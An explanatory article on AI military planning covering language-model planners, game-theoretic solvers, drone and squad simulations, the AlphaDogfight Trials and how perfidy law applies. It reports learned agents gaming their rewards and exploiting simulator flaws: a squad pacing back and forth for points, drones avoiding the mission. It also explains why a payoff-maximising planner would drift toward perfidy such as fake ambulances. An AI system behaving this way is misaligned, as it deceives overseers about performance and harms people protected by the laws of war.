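Sokota and colleagues conclude that practical AI is now achievable for many strategic problems, if people can build fast and accurate simulators of them. Such a simulator is easy to build for a board game, because the rules define the game completely. Straka and colleagues' simulator produces over 40 million frames per second on one processor. A battle simulator has to estimate how far a sound carries, how quickly a company moves in the dark and what frightened people do, and adding detail usually slows it down.

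### Planners that draw on human text

The best-known planning tools now reaching US commands use language models instead. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. When a staff officer asks for a course of action, the model can draw on manuals, histories and the documents the staff supplies, and write a plan in the staff's own vocabulary within minutes, without needing a simulator or a payoff table.

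The model also doesn't compute an equilibrium. It may describe an enemy reaction and amend the plan to meet it, as a staff does in a wargame, but this process doesn't establish that the enemy has no better reply. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested 13 language models in small games against copies of themselves, and used conventional algorithms to compute the equilibria for comparison.

In August 2024, the US Army offered small companies up to $2 million for work on such tools, according to Sweetspot's *Large Language Model (LLM) Course of Action Analysis (COAA)* (2024). Thunderforge, a larger program, is run by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology. Its software agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, now help planners at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of material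 promoting an e-book by the contractor Scale AI, reports that planning teams in an independent test completed mission analysis 36 percent faster, with output at least as good as that of control groups. The summary doesn't name the testing organisation or give the number of teams. Mission analysis comes before the staff develops any course of action, so the result is weak evidence of how well the plans would survive an enemy's response.

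A language model can operate other software, including simulators and equilibrium solvers, so the two approaches may merge. Writing for Scale AI, Tadross and Jonker say in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (2026) that Thunderforge's agents will run thousands of physics-based simulations overnight to test a plan. How much these runs add depends on how the simulated enemy, Red, behaves. If Red follows the same script every time, a thousand runs measure how chance affects the plan. The exercise becomes a game in the game-theory sense only if Red looks for the plan's weaknesses.

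Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched on 25 June 2026, covers both planning and targeting. Its main contractors are Palantir and Lumbra. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, an announcement by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), says the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action. The department says the network does not select or strike targets by itself, and its announcement does not describe any search for the enemy's best reply.

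Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks require more computation than a language model can perform, so the model is bound to make things up. This objection is weaker against an agent that can pass the calculation to a solver. A more practical problem, which a defence intelligence security official described to Defense One, is that many offices are building their own agents and it is already difficult to keep track of how each one performs.

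CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran and used AI tools to synthesise intelligence, prioritise targets and build strike packages (the groups of aircraft and weapons assigned to an attack). That is substantial use of AI in operational planning, but it isn't evidence that anyone used an equilibrium solver.

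### Programs that ask for game theory

The Pentagon has also paid for equilibrium solvers, though on a smaller scale. Tuomas Sandholm, whose group at Carnegie Mellon University built superhuman poker programs, founded the company Strategy Robot to apply the same methods to defence. HigherGov's *Computational Game Theory AI Solution with a Clear Air Force Stakeholder Need* records a $2.7 million Air Force contract that ran from December 2020 to August 2022. In the abstract, the company says it had worked on a planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018. It argues that most military settings are games of hidden information, yet planners explore both sides' options poorly, through tabletop exercises or "gut feel". The record shows that the company completed the contract but does not include how its plans performed.

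*SCEPTER*, from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, calls for software that can discover "novel and surprising courses of action" in simulated battles with up to 10,000 agents, running 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than real time. The software reaches this speed by simplifying the battle. People and more detailed simulators then check a few of the best plans, since a plan may succeed only because the simplified model got something wrong.

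DARPA hired three contractors to simplify the problem in different ways, according to Breaking Defense's *3 ways DARPA aims to tame 'strategic chaos' with AI*, from around 2023. Charles River Analytics combined experts' rules of thumb with machine learning. BAE Systems trained simplified copies of existing military simulators. Parallax Advanced Research asked experts to draw flowcharts of events and possible responses, then let an algorithm explore the paths. A retired Air Force master sergeant drew one with almost a thousand events. A flowchart-based planner can surprise its users only with an unusual path through events an expert has already drawn. The program's manager, Aaron Kofford, said at the time that the program was still at the "can this possibly work?" step.

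In May 2026 the Pentagon asked small companies for a game-theoretic planning engine. Govly's *SBIR Solicitation* lists the Strategic Capabilities Office as the buyer. According to the text of the call on G2Xchange, a contract-tracking site, current planning explores only a "vanishingly small fraction" of possible courses of action. The engine must compute approximate equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information and learn by self-play in detailed simulations.

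The call sets five requirements. The engine's plans must be demonstrably better than those of expert human planners, and defeating experienced red teams (people who play the enemy) matters most. Commanders must be able to understand why the engine recommends a plan, so it must build plans from separate parts that match military doctrine. It must scale from a single air combat to operations with thousands of assets. It must run on ordinary workstations or a small cluster of them. Finally, it must have a usable plan ready whenever someone stops it, and improve that plan given more time.

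Some of these requirements can conflict. Building plans from familiar parts makes them easier to explain, but may exclude the best plan. Beating red teams is also a different standard from approximating an equilibrium, because a team of people will try far fewer replies than an algorithm trained to exploit the plan. Under the call, the engine should need no prior assumptions about enemy tactics, but someone still has to specify the enemy's capabilities and aims. None of the five requirements covers rules of engagement. A developer would have to build those rules into the simulator's action list or payoffs, or leave the staff to check plans against them afterwards.

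Applicants had until 24 June to apply and needed an existing prototype with measured results against expert human teams, according to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026).

DARPA's *DISCORD* (2026), a related competition that opened on 15 May, calls for a "tactics engine" that uses live sensor data and simulation to give commanders a portfolio of diverse strategies. The solicitation, as FedOps reproduces it, lists game theory among the methods DARPA wants and sets out two 12-month phases. DARPA expects the variety to let commanders use their own judgement in ways that enemies cannot accurately predict. Variety alone isn't enough, because a commander who always picks the boldest plan is still predictable.

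*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre, argues that most AI systems treat an enemy's deliberate moves as chance events. It adds that the chess, Go and poker programs are built for pure competition, whereas a machine in an army must also cooperate with teammates and commanders. The article proposes a framework for such machines but leaves much of the technology to future research.

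### Results on military problems

Learned planning has been much less successful in published tests in combat simulations than in board games. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024), a dissertation by a US Marine officer, divided decisions among several levels of command so that each learned policy faced a smaller problem. The full hierarchy did not improve performance in its first tests, although some of its components helped on their own.

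Jiang's swarm study of August 2026 took its problem from another Pentagon call. US Special Operations Command wanted software that could coordinate at least 200 drones, generate game-theoretic plans for both sides and turn the commander's intent into a formula, according to Sweetspot's *Replanning for Evasive Autonomy to Counter Threats* (2026). In Jiang's invented scenario, 25 Blue drones had to reach a target that Red defended with three air-defence sites, three mobile interceptors and two jammers. Blue succeeded if at least 30 percent of its original drones were at the target at the same time.

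Jiang represented the commander's intent with five weights, for progress, survival, enemy losses, time and risk. The full method used the policy-space loop to train both sides. It trained Blue under randomly chosen weights so that a commander could change them later without retraining, and cut communication links at random during training to prepare the drones for jamming. The comparison included a simple handwritten controller that steered each drone towards the target and away from threats and other drones.

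| Blue controller | Success with no random link cuts | Success with 75% of links cut |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 100% | 100% |
| Trained against a scripted Red | 27% | 35% |
| Same, with link cuts in training | 35% | 62% |
| Trained against a scripted Red under varying intent weights | 0% | 4% |
| Full game-theoretic method | 0% | 1% |

These figures are averages over five training runs. In a second set of five, the ranking at the top was the same, and both methods with varying weights had zero success. Changing the weights after training also made little difference. The full method never completed the mission under any of four statements of intent, and 78 to 81 percent of its drones survived under each.

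The experiment cannot isolate the effect of game theory, so the table is weaker evidence against it than it seems. Varying the intent weights brought success close to zero even without the policy-space loop, and Jiang did not test the loop without the weights. Training was also limited. The loop ran eight times on one consumer graphics card and gave each new policy 80 training updates, compared with 600 for the policies trained against a scripted Red. A few handwritten rules also win the scenario every time, which leaves little room for a cleverer strategy to do better.

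Game-theoretic training is supposed to make a policy harder to exploit, and Jiang tested this by training a new Red to beat a frozen Blue policy. Red's average score was 0.24 against the full method and −0.39 against the policy trained on a scripted opponent, a difference well within the noise. An earlier version of the test had shown a tenfold advantage for the full method, but its reward penalised drones for coming within detection range, and both policies had learned to avoid the mission. The advantage vanished when Jiang corrected the reward. Jiang did not run this test on the handwritten controller, so its perfect record might not hold against a Red trained to beat it.

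Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, tested how much a plan's apparent quality depends on how hard the enemy searches for a reply. They generated 50 artificial scenarios, including urban operations, attacks on air defences and humanitarian evacuations. When Red replied to Blue's plan with one random plan, Blue won 46 scenarios (92 percent). When Red drew eight plans and kept the best, Blue won 41 (82 percent). A staff that tests its plan against one enemy reply would therefore tend to overrate it.

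Their "best reply" is limited, though. Each plan gets a quality score q, which adds points for effectiveness and subtracts them for cost and risk. Blue's advantage is (q_Blue − q_Red + 2)/4, so Red reduces it by choosing its own highest-scoring plan, whatever Blue does. A feint therefore cannot gain anything by drawing the enemy to the wrong place. The test shows that the best of eight random plans usually beats a single random plan, but it doesn't show Red adapting to Blue. Vidra and colleagues also tried five specialised Blue software agents, with Red agents criticising their proposals. Blue regained most of its lost average advantage, but its win rate stayed at 82 percent.

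In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) of the US Army Cyber Institute asked whether reinforcement learning could help a small-unit leader who has only a few hours to plan. In the simulation, a squad of about ten soldiers attacked an enemy squad in a mock village at an Army training centre in California. The software had six hours to produce a plan on a desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000.

Early attempts took more than eight hours. Five later versions finished in under four, but none produced a successful attack. In three of them, the squad killed no enemies and lost no soldiers. Corbett attributes this to training settling too early on paths that were only locally good. The rewards may also have contributed. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, and each decision that brought the soldiers closer to the enemy earned 0.002. An attempt could last 5,000 steps, so if the squad made a decision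 at every step, approaching alone could earn up to 10 points. One version averaged 8.2 points without killing anyone, and of the rewards Corbett lists, only the bonus for getting closer could account for this. A step back also lost fewer points than a step forward earned, so the squad could gain points by walking back and forth.

Corbett concludes that pure reinforcement learning is probably insufficient for planning at this speed. The simulator ran at 50 times real time, while the Stratego simulator performs millions of updates per second, so the squad had far less practice in the time available. The simulated battle was also crude, since soldiers could not take cover inside buildings or call for artillery. Corbett proposes to start training from the leader's own plan and improve on it, but has not yet tested this. This should shorten the search, but it may also keep the software close to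 the leader's plan and make it less likely to find a tactic that nobody on the staff would have tried.

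## Why learned tactics surprise people

A tactic can surprise the enemy who faces it, the commander who approves it, or the engineers who built the software, and it can surprise any one of them without surprising the others.

Suppose the battalion's software recommends the same feint at the ford as the staff. If the feint deceives the defenders, it surprises only them. If the software instead recommends using empty trucks with their headlights on, that could surprise only the commander, because the engineers may have watched the trick in thousands of training runs and the defenders may remember it from an earlier war.

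A program's behavior can surprise its engineers without seeming unusual to anyone else. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes software that Lockheed Martin trained to fly a simulated F-16 fighter. The same program could win a fight on one kind of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. Its outputs differed by about a millionth, probably because the chips rounded numbers differently. The program made 50 decisions per simulated second, and the differences grew until the aircraft flew a different path. Someone watching may not have seen anything odd in the flying.

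Surprising the enemy is usually an advantage. A plan that surprises the commander takes longer to approve, because someone first has to work out why it should succeed. If a plan surprises the engineers, the software or its simulator may not behave as they thought, so they have a reason to stop and check.

### Wider search and random play

In 2016, DeepMind's AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, recounts that one of AlphaGo's moves so stunned Lee that he left the room. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play that move, based on 30 million expert moves.

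That figure measures human habit, not the quality of the move. AlphaGo assessed quality separately, by playing ahead from each candidate move and estimating how often it led to a win. Go players learn from one another's games, so experts can neglect the same options for generations. A program that searches on its own can find options they missed. Yet the move was an ordinary legal one that any beginner could have played, a stone on an empty point.

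A related program, AlphaZero, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. It gives up pieces early for advantages that appear much later, and grandmasters have since explored new openings because of it. But unusual moves are not always good. Scharre also points out that game-playing programs often end up with a poor strategy because it is easier to find than a better one.

Random play surprises people in a different way. Libratus, one of the poker programs from Sandholm's group, made bets as large as twenty times the pot. It also divided its bets among several sizes in a way that Daniel McAulay, one of the professionals it beat, thought no human could match. The large bets were unfamiliar because people had seldom tried them. Choosing among sizes at random is a mixed strategy, which hides the player's cards. If a player bets heavily only with strong hands, opponents soon learn to fold,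 so a good player also makes the same bet with some weak hands.

Novel tactics tend to lose their value once the enemy has seen them and can learn to expect them, as Go players did with AlphaGo's unfamiliar moves. A good random mixture of tactics, like the airport patrol schedules, stays useful after the enemy has studied it. The engineers need not be surprised by the program's choices, since they built it to randomise.

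### Precision and indifference to custom

Some tactics are well known but too difficult for people to carry out. In the computer game Dota 2, two teams of five characters fight for control of a map, and every player knows that a team should strike together. OpenAI Five, a set of five cooperating programs, could land its attacks at the right instant with just enough damage to kill. Its developers had delayed its reactions by 200 milliseconds to match a human's, so its advantage came largely from precision and coordination.

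OpenAI Five also did not follow some of the human players' customs. Human teammates usually divide the map among themselves and seldom trade places. The programs moved their characters around more freely, and they attacked with badly wounded characters when most people would have retreated.

Training by reward reinforces a custom only if following it raises the program's score. Some customs are only habits and can be dropped without harm, but others exist for a reason that the designers left out of the simulation. A program that drops one of these may do well in training and badly outside it.

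### The AlphaDogfight Trials

In 2019 DARPA invited eight teams to build software that could win a dogfight, a close-range battle between fighter aircraft. The entrants ranged from Lockheed Martin to Heron Systems, which had just 30 employees (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator and ran the contest. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' account.

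Each fight was between two simulated aircraft armed only with guns. The teams flew F-15s in the first of three trials and F-16s after that, according to Trevithick. The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly. Each program set its aircraft's throttle and steering surfaces fifty times per simulated second. It received its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation.

The gun fired no shells. As Pope and colleagues explain, an aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a cone two degrees wide extending from its nose. If d is the distance in feet, the damage per second was

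(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

which rises from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet. A pilot won when the opponent's health reached zero or the opponent flew below 1,000 feet. After 300 seconds the fight was a draw.

The laboratory supplied practice opponents and trained the best of them by self-play, in which each new version faced its stronger predecessors more often than its weaker ones. Lockheed Martin's team also used self-play, along with thirty other opponents.

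Colonel Dan Javorsek, the former F-16 pilot who managed the contest for DARPA, told Popular Science for *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that in the first trial, in late 2019, many programs flew into the ground or ignored the enemy and flew away. By the second trial, in January 2020, their behaviour looked like dogfighting.

The final event took place online from 18 to 20 August 2020. Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in its semi-final, then Lockheed Martin 16–4. Heron's program turned straight towards the enemy, fired as the two aircraft closed and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

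The dogfight between Heron's and Lockheed's aircraft was mainly a contest of aim. Ben Bell, a machine learning engineer at Heron, told Sandboxx News (*AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*) that the two aircraft often had their noses pointed at each other and were both doing damage. Heron won many of those exchanges when Lockheed's nose drifted off target by one degree.

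A head-on gun attack gives a person very little time to aim. Two jets flying at each other, each at 500 miles per hour, close at about 1,470 feet per second, so they cross the gun's range in 1.7 seconds. To stay within one degree of the target's centre, the shooter must aim to within 52 feet at the start of the pass and 9 feet at the end. Pilots already knew about head-on gun attacks, but one told Scharre that the program's shots were "almost impossible" for humans.

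Heron's program then fought an Air National Guard pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. Banger wore a virtual reality headset. The program won all five fights, and he never hit it.

Scharre gives the score as 15–0, but DeMay and colleagues and DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) give 5–0. Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the instructor course 5–0, so 15–0 may combine several matches, though that is a guess.

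Surprise does not explain the result well, because the tactic worked against an opponent who expected it. Banger had watched the earlier rounds and knew that the program would attack head-on. In the fifth fight he made turns of up to nine times the force of gravity to stay out of its aim, and he survived longer but still lost.

Training habits did make a difference. Air Force instructions prohibit pilots from passing within 500 feet of each other in these exercises and restrict the angle from which they may fire the gun. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the program did not need to follow these instructions and exploited the habits Banger had formed under them. The 500-foot limit may or may not apply in a real battle.

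The engineers had less reason to be surprised than the pilots, because the people who wrote the rewards could explain the head-on attack even though nobody had programmed it. Lockheed Martin's software switched among three learned policies. The reward for one favoured getting behind the enemy, as pilots learn to do. The rewards for the other two, the "shooters", did not depend on the angle to the enemy's tail, so those policies learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Host reports in *Heron Systems turns focus to small UAVs after DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials win* that Heron studied its own program by replaying its flights and debriefing them with a subcontractor to find problems.

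Bell said Heron's program gave equal weight to damaging the enemy and protecting itself, and would accept a 51 percent chance of a kill as the aircraft met. If every failure meant being shot down, an air force that fought at those odds would lose 49 aircraft for every 51 it destroyed. Accepting those odds is sensible in a contest that counts only wins, but few commanders would do so with real crews. Bell added that the company could make the program more cautious about its own safety.

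### Discovery or artefact

After the match, Javorsek suggested that the program might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that nobody had considered, according to The Next Web. A simulator artefact is a tactic that works only because the simulation differs from the real world. If the head-on attack was one, the pilots learned very little about real air combat from it.

The flying was probably realistic, because JSBSim has a good reputation for accuracy and Heron's program stayed within the F-16's real limits. Lockheed Martin's program also learned to attack head-on, so the tactic is unlikely to be a quirk of Heron's software. But both programs trained in the same simulator, and a flaw in it could have led both to the same tactic.

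The aiming is much more doubtful. Hunt argues in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that a program in a real aircraft would not have known its opponent's position so perfectly. The head-on attack depends on this knowledge more than most tactics do, because the shooter has under two seconds and a margin of one degree. A real sensor with a slight delay or error could remove much of Heron's advantage. Banger's headset showed him similar information, but he had to read it and react, while the program could use every number directly.

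The simulator also made the attack less dangerous than it would be in the air. Pope and colleagues do not list a collision among the ways a fight could end, and the winner did not have to fly through the wreckage. The Center for Public Integrity gives wreckage as a practical reason for pilots to keep their distance, since debris can destroy the engine of the aircraft that fired. At the closing speed above, a pilot who destroys an enemy 500 feet ahead has about a third of a second to avoid the debris.

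Engineers could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the simulator at a time.

| In the simulator | In a real fight | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact data on the opponent | Late and imperfect sensor data | Add realistic errors and delays |
| Damage from pointing the nose | Shells that take time to arrive and spread out | Simulate each burst of fire |
| No listed penalty for collisions | Both aircraft may be lost | Count a collision as a loss for both sides |
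| No danger from wreckage | Debris can destroy the winner | Simulate debris after a close kill |

After each change they should test the old program and also train a new one. The old program may fail only because its inputs differ from those it was trained on, which would be little evidence about the tactic. If newly trained programs still attack head-on and win with every change in place, the tactic is probably a discovery. If they go back to chasing the enemy's tail as soon as collisions count, it was an artefact of leaving collisions out. The head-on attack could also remain useful but win far less often than 16 times in 20.

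Testing in a second simulator, built by a different team, would help catch mistakes the first team missed. Flight tests can catch mistakes that both simulators share. But a flight test that keeps the aircraft a safe distance apart can check only the start of a head-on pass, not the end, where the simulator is least trustworthy.

A good explanation of why a tactic works also helps, because it shows engineers which feature to test first. If the explanation is "It aims better than any pilot," they can start with the sensors. If nobody can explain why a tactic wins, they don't know which simplification to suspect and have to vary everything. The same is true of the battalion commander's trucks until someone can explain how the defenders are supposed to interpret the headlights.

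Other programs give some reason for caution. Lockheed Martin's rounding problem shows that a tiny change could turn a win into a loss, and a real aircraft differs from its model by far more than a millionth. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games online, but Scharre notes that OpenAI's engineers had to modify it whenever the game's developer added a character or changed the map. A learned policy can fit its training environment very closely, and its scores there don't measure that fit.

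Pilots later fought AI in real aircraft. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* reports that the Air Force would not say who won the first of these dogfights, which used the X-62A, a modified F-16. In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall described AI and an experienced pilot as "roughly an even fight", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That is much closer than the AI's 5–0 win in simulation, as one would expect if the simulator had favoured the software. But the programs, pilots and conditions all differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the simulator.

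### Air combat since 2025

Some researchers still train programs with unrealistically effective guns. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses JSBSim and carefully models two different aircraft, but its cannon reaches 3.5 kilometres and covers an angle of eight degrees, so at full range it can hit anything in a circle nearly 500 metres across. A target within the cannon's reach has an 80 percent chance of being destroyed at each simulation step, so its chance of surviving two steps is 4 percent. Each step lasts a hundredth of a second. Programs trained this way may learn useful teamwork, but any tactic that relies on a brief shot from long range is suspect.

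Flight tests have begun to drop the assumption of perfect information. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* reports that in April 2026 an AI agent flew the X-62A using data from an onboard infrared sensor and completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights. Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, describes the agent guiding the aircraft into position for an intercept. This is good evidence that learned software can find and approach a real target without being told where it is. The flights did not test the harder task of holding a gun within one degree of an oncoming fighter.

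In another project, Have Remy, engineers trained software to dodge missiles in randomly varied simulations, then flew the best versions on the same aircraft. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* reports that the flight tests still used simulated missiles. Varying the simulation makes artefacts less likely, because a trick that depends on one exact setting will fail when the setting changes. It does not protect against a mistake present in every simulation, and the simulated missiles could carry such a mistake into the flight tests.

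Much of the recent work concerns combat beyond visual range, where pilots fight with missiles and sensors against aircraft they can't see. On 28 May and 3 June 2025, Centaur, an agent that the German company Helsing trained by self-play, flew a Swedish Gripen E fighter against a human pilot in another Gripen. Taylor (2025), in *AI agent completes air combat test flight on Gripen E fighter*, reports that Centaur manoeuvred and issued commands to fire, with a safety pilot ready to take over. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard-fleet F-16 that engineers had adapted without changing its core software. The program's manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, said many hard questions remained about how combat AI would perform and how far people could trust it in the confusion of modern war.

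Saab, which makes the Gripen, has since flown its own agent. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports that the company trained it in simulation before testing it in the air. According to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*, Saab expects the technology to enter operational testing or use within months.

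Discoveries are harder to tell from simulator artefacts in long-range combat than in a dogfight. In a dogfight both sides can see each other, and a replay shows what each was reacting to. At long range a tactic may succeed because of what the enemy's radar missed or what the enemy pilot wrongly believed, and the simulator's designers have to guess at both. Flying the tactic against a friendly pilot in the same type of aircraft can test the manoeuvres and the sensors, but not how an enemy with different equipment and training would respond.

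## Which rules an unusual tactic breaks, if any

Even if further tests showed that the head-on gun attack worked in real aircraft, an air force would still have to decide whether its pilots or software may use it. The attack is nearly impossible for a person to fly, and US training rules forbid it, but neither fact determines whether a commander may allow it in combat.

A tactic can depart from habit, doctrine, peacetime training rules, rules of engagement or the law of armed conflict. Different people set these norms for different reasons, so a departure can be anything from harmless to criminal.

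### Five kinds of norm

| Norm | Who sets it | What it is for | What follows from a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Nobody; people copy what has worked | Saves thought and helps teammates predict each other | Surprise, but no breach of any rule |
| Doctrine | The armed service, in its manuals | Gives units that have never met a common way of working | The commander should have a good reason |
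| Training rules | The service's training authorities | Prevents accidents in exercises | The exercise stops, and the crew has to account for it |
| Rules of engagement | National authorities, with tighter limits from commanders | Keeps force within the law, national policy and the needs of the mission | Disobedience, where the nation treats the rules as commands |
| Law of armed conflict | States, through treaties and custom | Limits the harm that war does | The act is unlawful, and a serious breach may be a war crime |

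Doctrine is the hardest of these to classify, because armies expect commanders to use judgement in following it. Haywood treated a departure from the US doctrine on enemy capabilities as a risk for the commander to weigh, not as an offence. But a commander can order a unit to follow a particular procedure, and a subordinate who ignores it has disobeyed an order.

The norms also differ in who can lift them. Anyone can drop a habit, but a unit that wants an exception to a training rule must ask for a waiver under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022). For some rules, the director of operations at Air Combat Command decides whether to grant it. Higher authority can widen the rules of engagement, but nobody in the chain of command can waive the law of armed conflict.

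A tactic surprises people when it is far from habit or doctrine, as AlphaGo's famous move was. Whether a force may use it depends on the law, the rules of engagement and the force's current orders. For example, shooting pilots as they parachute from crippled aircraft is an obvious way to weaken an enemy air force, since trained pilots are hard to replace, and no military staff would find it novel. But the US Army and Marine Corps manual on the law of war, *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* (2019), lists people parachuting from aircraft in distress among those whom forces may not attack. A planning program that scored points for each enemy pilot killed might find this prohibited tactic quickly.

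### Classifying the head-on gun attack

Under the Air Force manual, attackers must stop any gun attack at more than 135 degrees of aspect once the aircraft are within 9,000 feet of each other. Aspect is the angle from the target's tail, at 0 degrees, to its nose, at 180, so the rule bans close gun attacks from within 45 degrees of the nose, except in some fights between fighters and helicopters. Two jets flying head-on at 500 miles per hour each would pass each other about six seconds after the ban begins. The simulated gun's whole range in the AlphaDogfight Trials lay inside 9,000 feet, so every head-on shot Heron's program fired would have broken the rule. This edition of the manual is two years newer than the trials, but it shows how far the program was from what pilots practise.

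The rule is evidently meant to keep aircraft from colliding, since the manual lists it under "Separation of Aircraft", along with the 500-foot minimum distance and an instruction that aircraft meeting head-on should normally each turn right. A US Navy training manual, *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, states the ban more directly: "head-on guns are prohibited". Under the Navy's rules, any violation ends the engagement with the call "Knock it off".

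These rules apply to training. The Air Force manual also requires most crews who simulate gun attacks to fly without ammunition or with the gun made safe, which would be unworkable in combat.

The angle of attack has little legal significance in combat. According to *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C*, the law doesn't limit the degree of force against enemy military objectives when an attacker expects no harm to civilians or their property and causes no wanton destruction. Attackers need not warn enemy combatants or give them a chance to surrender first. If the fight took place over a town, the proportionality judgement would have to consider the people under the falling wreckage, whatever the angle of the shot.

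Rules of engagement would determine whether the pilot may attack this aircraft. The attack might be forbidden, for example, because the higher authority has not declared the aircraft's force hostile or because the aircraft is on the wrong side of a border. The rules would rarely specify an angle of attack, because they leave tactics to commanders. But a commander who is short of aircraft could order pilots to stay at least 500 feet from the enemy, and a head-on attack that came closer would break that order.

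The attack departs from usual practice and breaks training rules in an exercise, but it is not in itself unlawful, and rules of engagement would not normally forbid it. Engineers need to record when each training rule applies as well as what it forbids, because copying every rule into a combat simulator would remove the tactic before anyone could assess it, while leaving them all out would produce software that is dangerous to train alongside.

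### Lawful tricks and perfidy

Many surprising tactics deceive the enemy, and the law allows some kinds of deception and prohibits others. The main text is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts much of the article's prohibition.

Article 37 permits ruses of war, which are acts that break no rule of international law and are meant to mislead an enemy or make him act recklessly. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* also treats ambushes, sniper attacks, air raids, surprise raids behind enemy lines and diversionary attacks as lawful.

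Perfidy has a narrower definition than the everyday word suggests. The article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by an act with two features:

1. It leads the enemy to believe that international law either protects him or obliges him to protect someone else.
2. The person doing it intends to betray that belief.

Examples of perfidy from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) include feigning surrender, feigning wounds, posing as a civilian and misusing the red cross emblem. Jackson's *Perfidy in Non-International Armed Conflicts* adds soldiers' use of a white flag to lure an enemy into the open.

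A deception is perfidy only if it misleads the enemy about legal protection. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre on cyber defence, draws this requirement from commentaries on the Protocol and on customary law. The requirement explains why an army may feign a retreat but not a surrender. *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* notes that retreating soldiers remain lawful targets and that a retreat may be a ruse, so a defender who stops firing at them has made a tactical mistake. But the law requires a defender to stop firing at soldiers with their hands up, and an attacker who exploits this makes it more dangerous for anyone else to surrender.

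*Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* argues that the current law fails to prevent this kind of erosion. One difficulty is the limited scope of Article 37. According to *Treachery and Perfidy*, a US Army course text, the ICRC could not win support for an absolute ban on perfidy, so the article covers only acts that lead to death, injury or capture. Other rules in the Protocol partly address this by forbidding improper use of the red cross emblem and the flag of truce, even if nobody is harmed.

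Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers capture. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law includes capture, as Article 37 does. The rule in *FM 6-27/MCTP 11-10C* mentions only killing and wounding. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual, as quoted by CCDCOE, suggests that this kind of deception may be permissible when its purpose is to capture enemy personnel. The statute of the International Criminal Court does not make treacherous capture a crime, according to Case Matrix Network. Two allies running the same planning software could therefore need different limits on it.

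### Why a planner would be drawn towards perfidy

A law-abiding enemy does not shoot at ambulances, relief trucks or people who are surrendering. A program that only maximises its payoff could therefore imitate any of these to stop the enemy from shooting.

Suppose the battalion's engineers reach the bridge half the time in army trucks and nine times in ten in ambulances. If reaching it is worth 100 points, the ambulances add 40 points on average. A planner that can choose ambulances will do so unless its designers impose a penalty of more than 40 points. Using ambulances to carry combat engineers to the bridge is clearly an abuse of the red cross emblem under the law, and it is perfidy if the engineers use the disguise to kill the sentries.

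Self-play shows what the ban protects. Once Blue's ambulances carry attackers, Red will start to learn to fire on them. Let p be the share of ambulances that are fake. Suppose Red loses 10 points when attackers get through and 2 points when it destroys a real ambulance. Firing saves Red 10p on average and costs it 2(1 − p), so it pays when

10p > 2(1 − p), which means p > 1/6.

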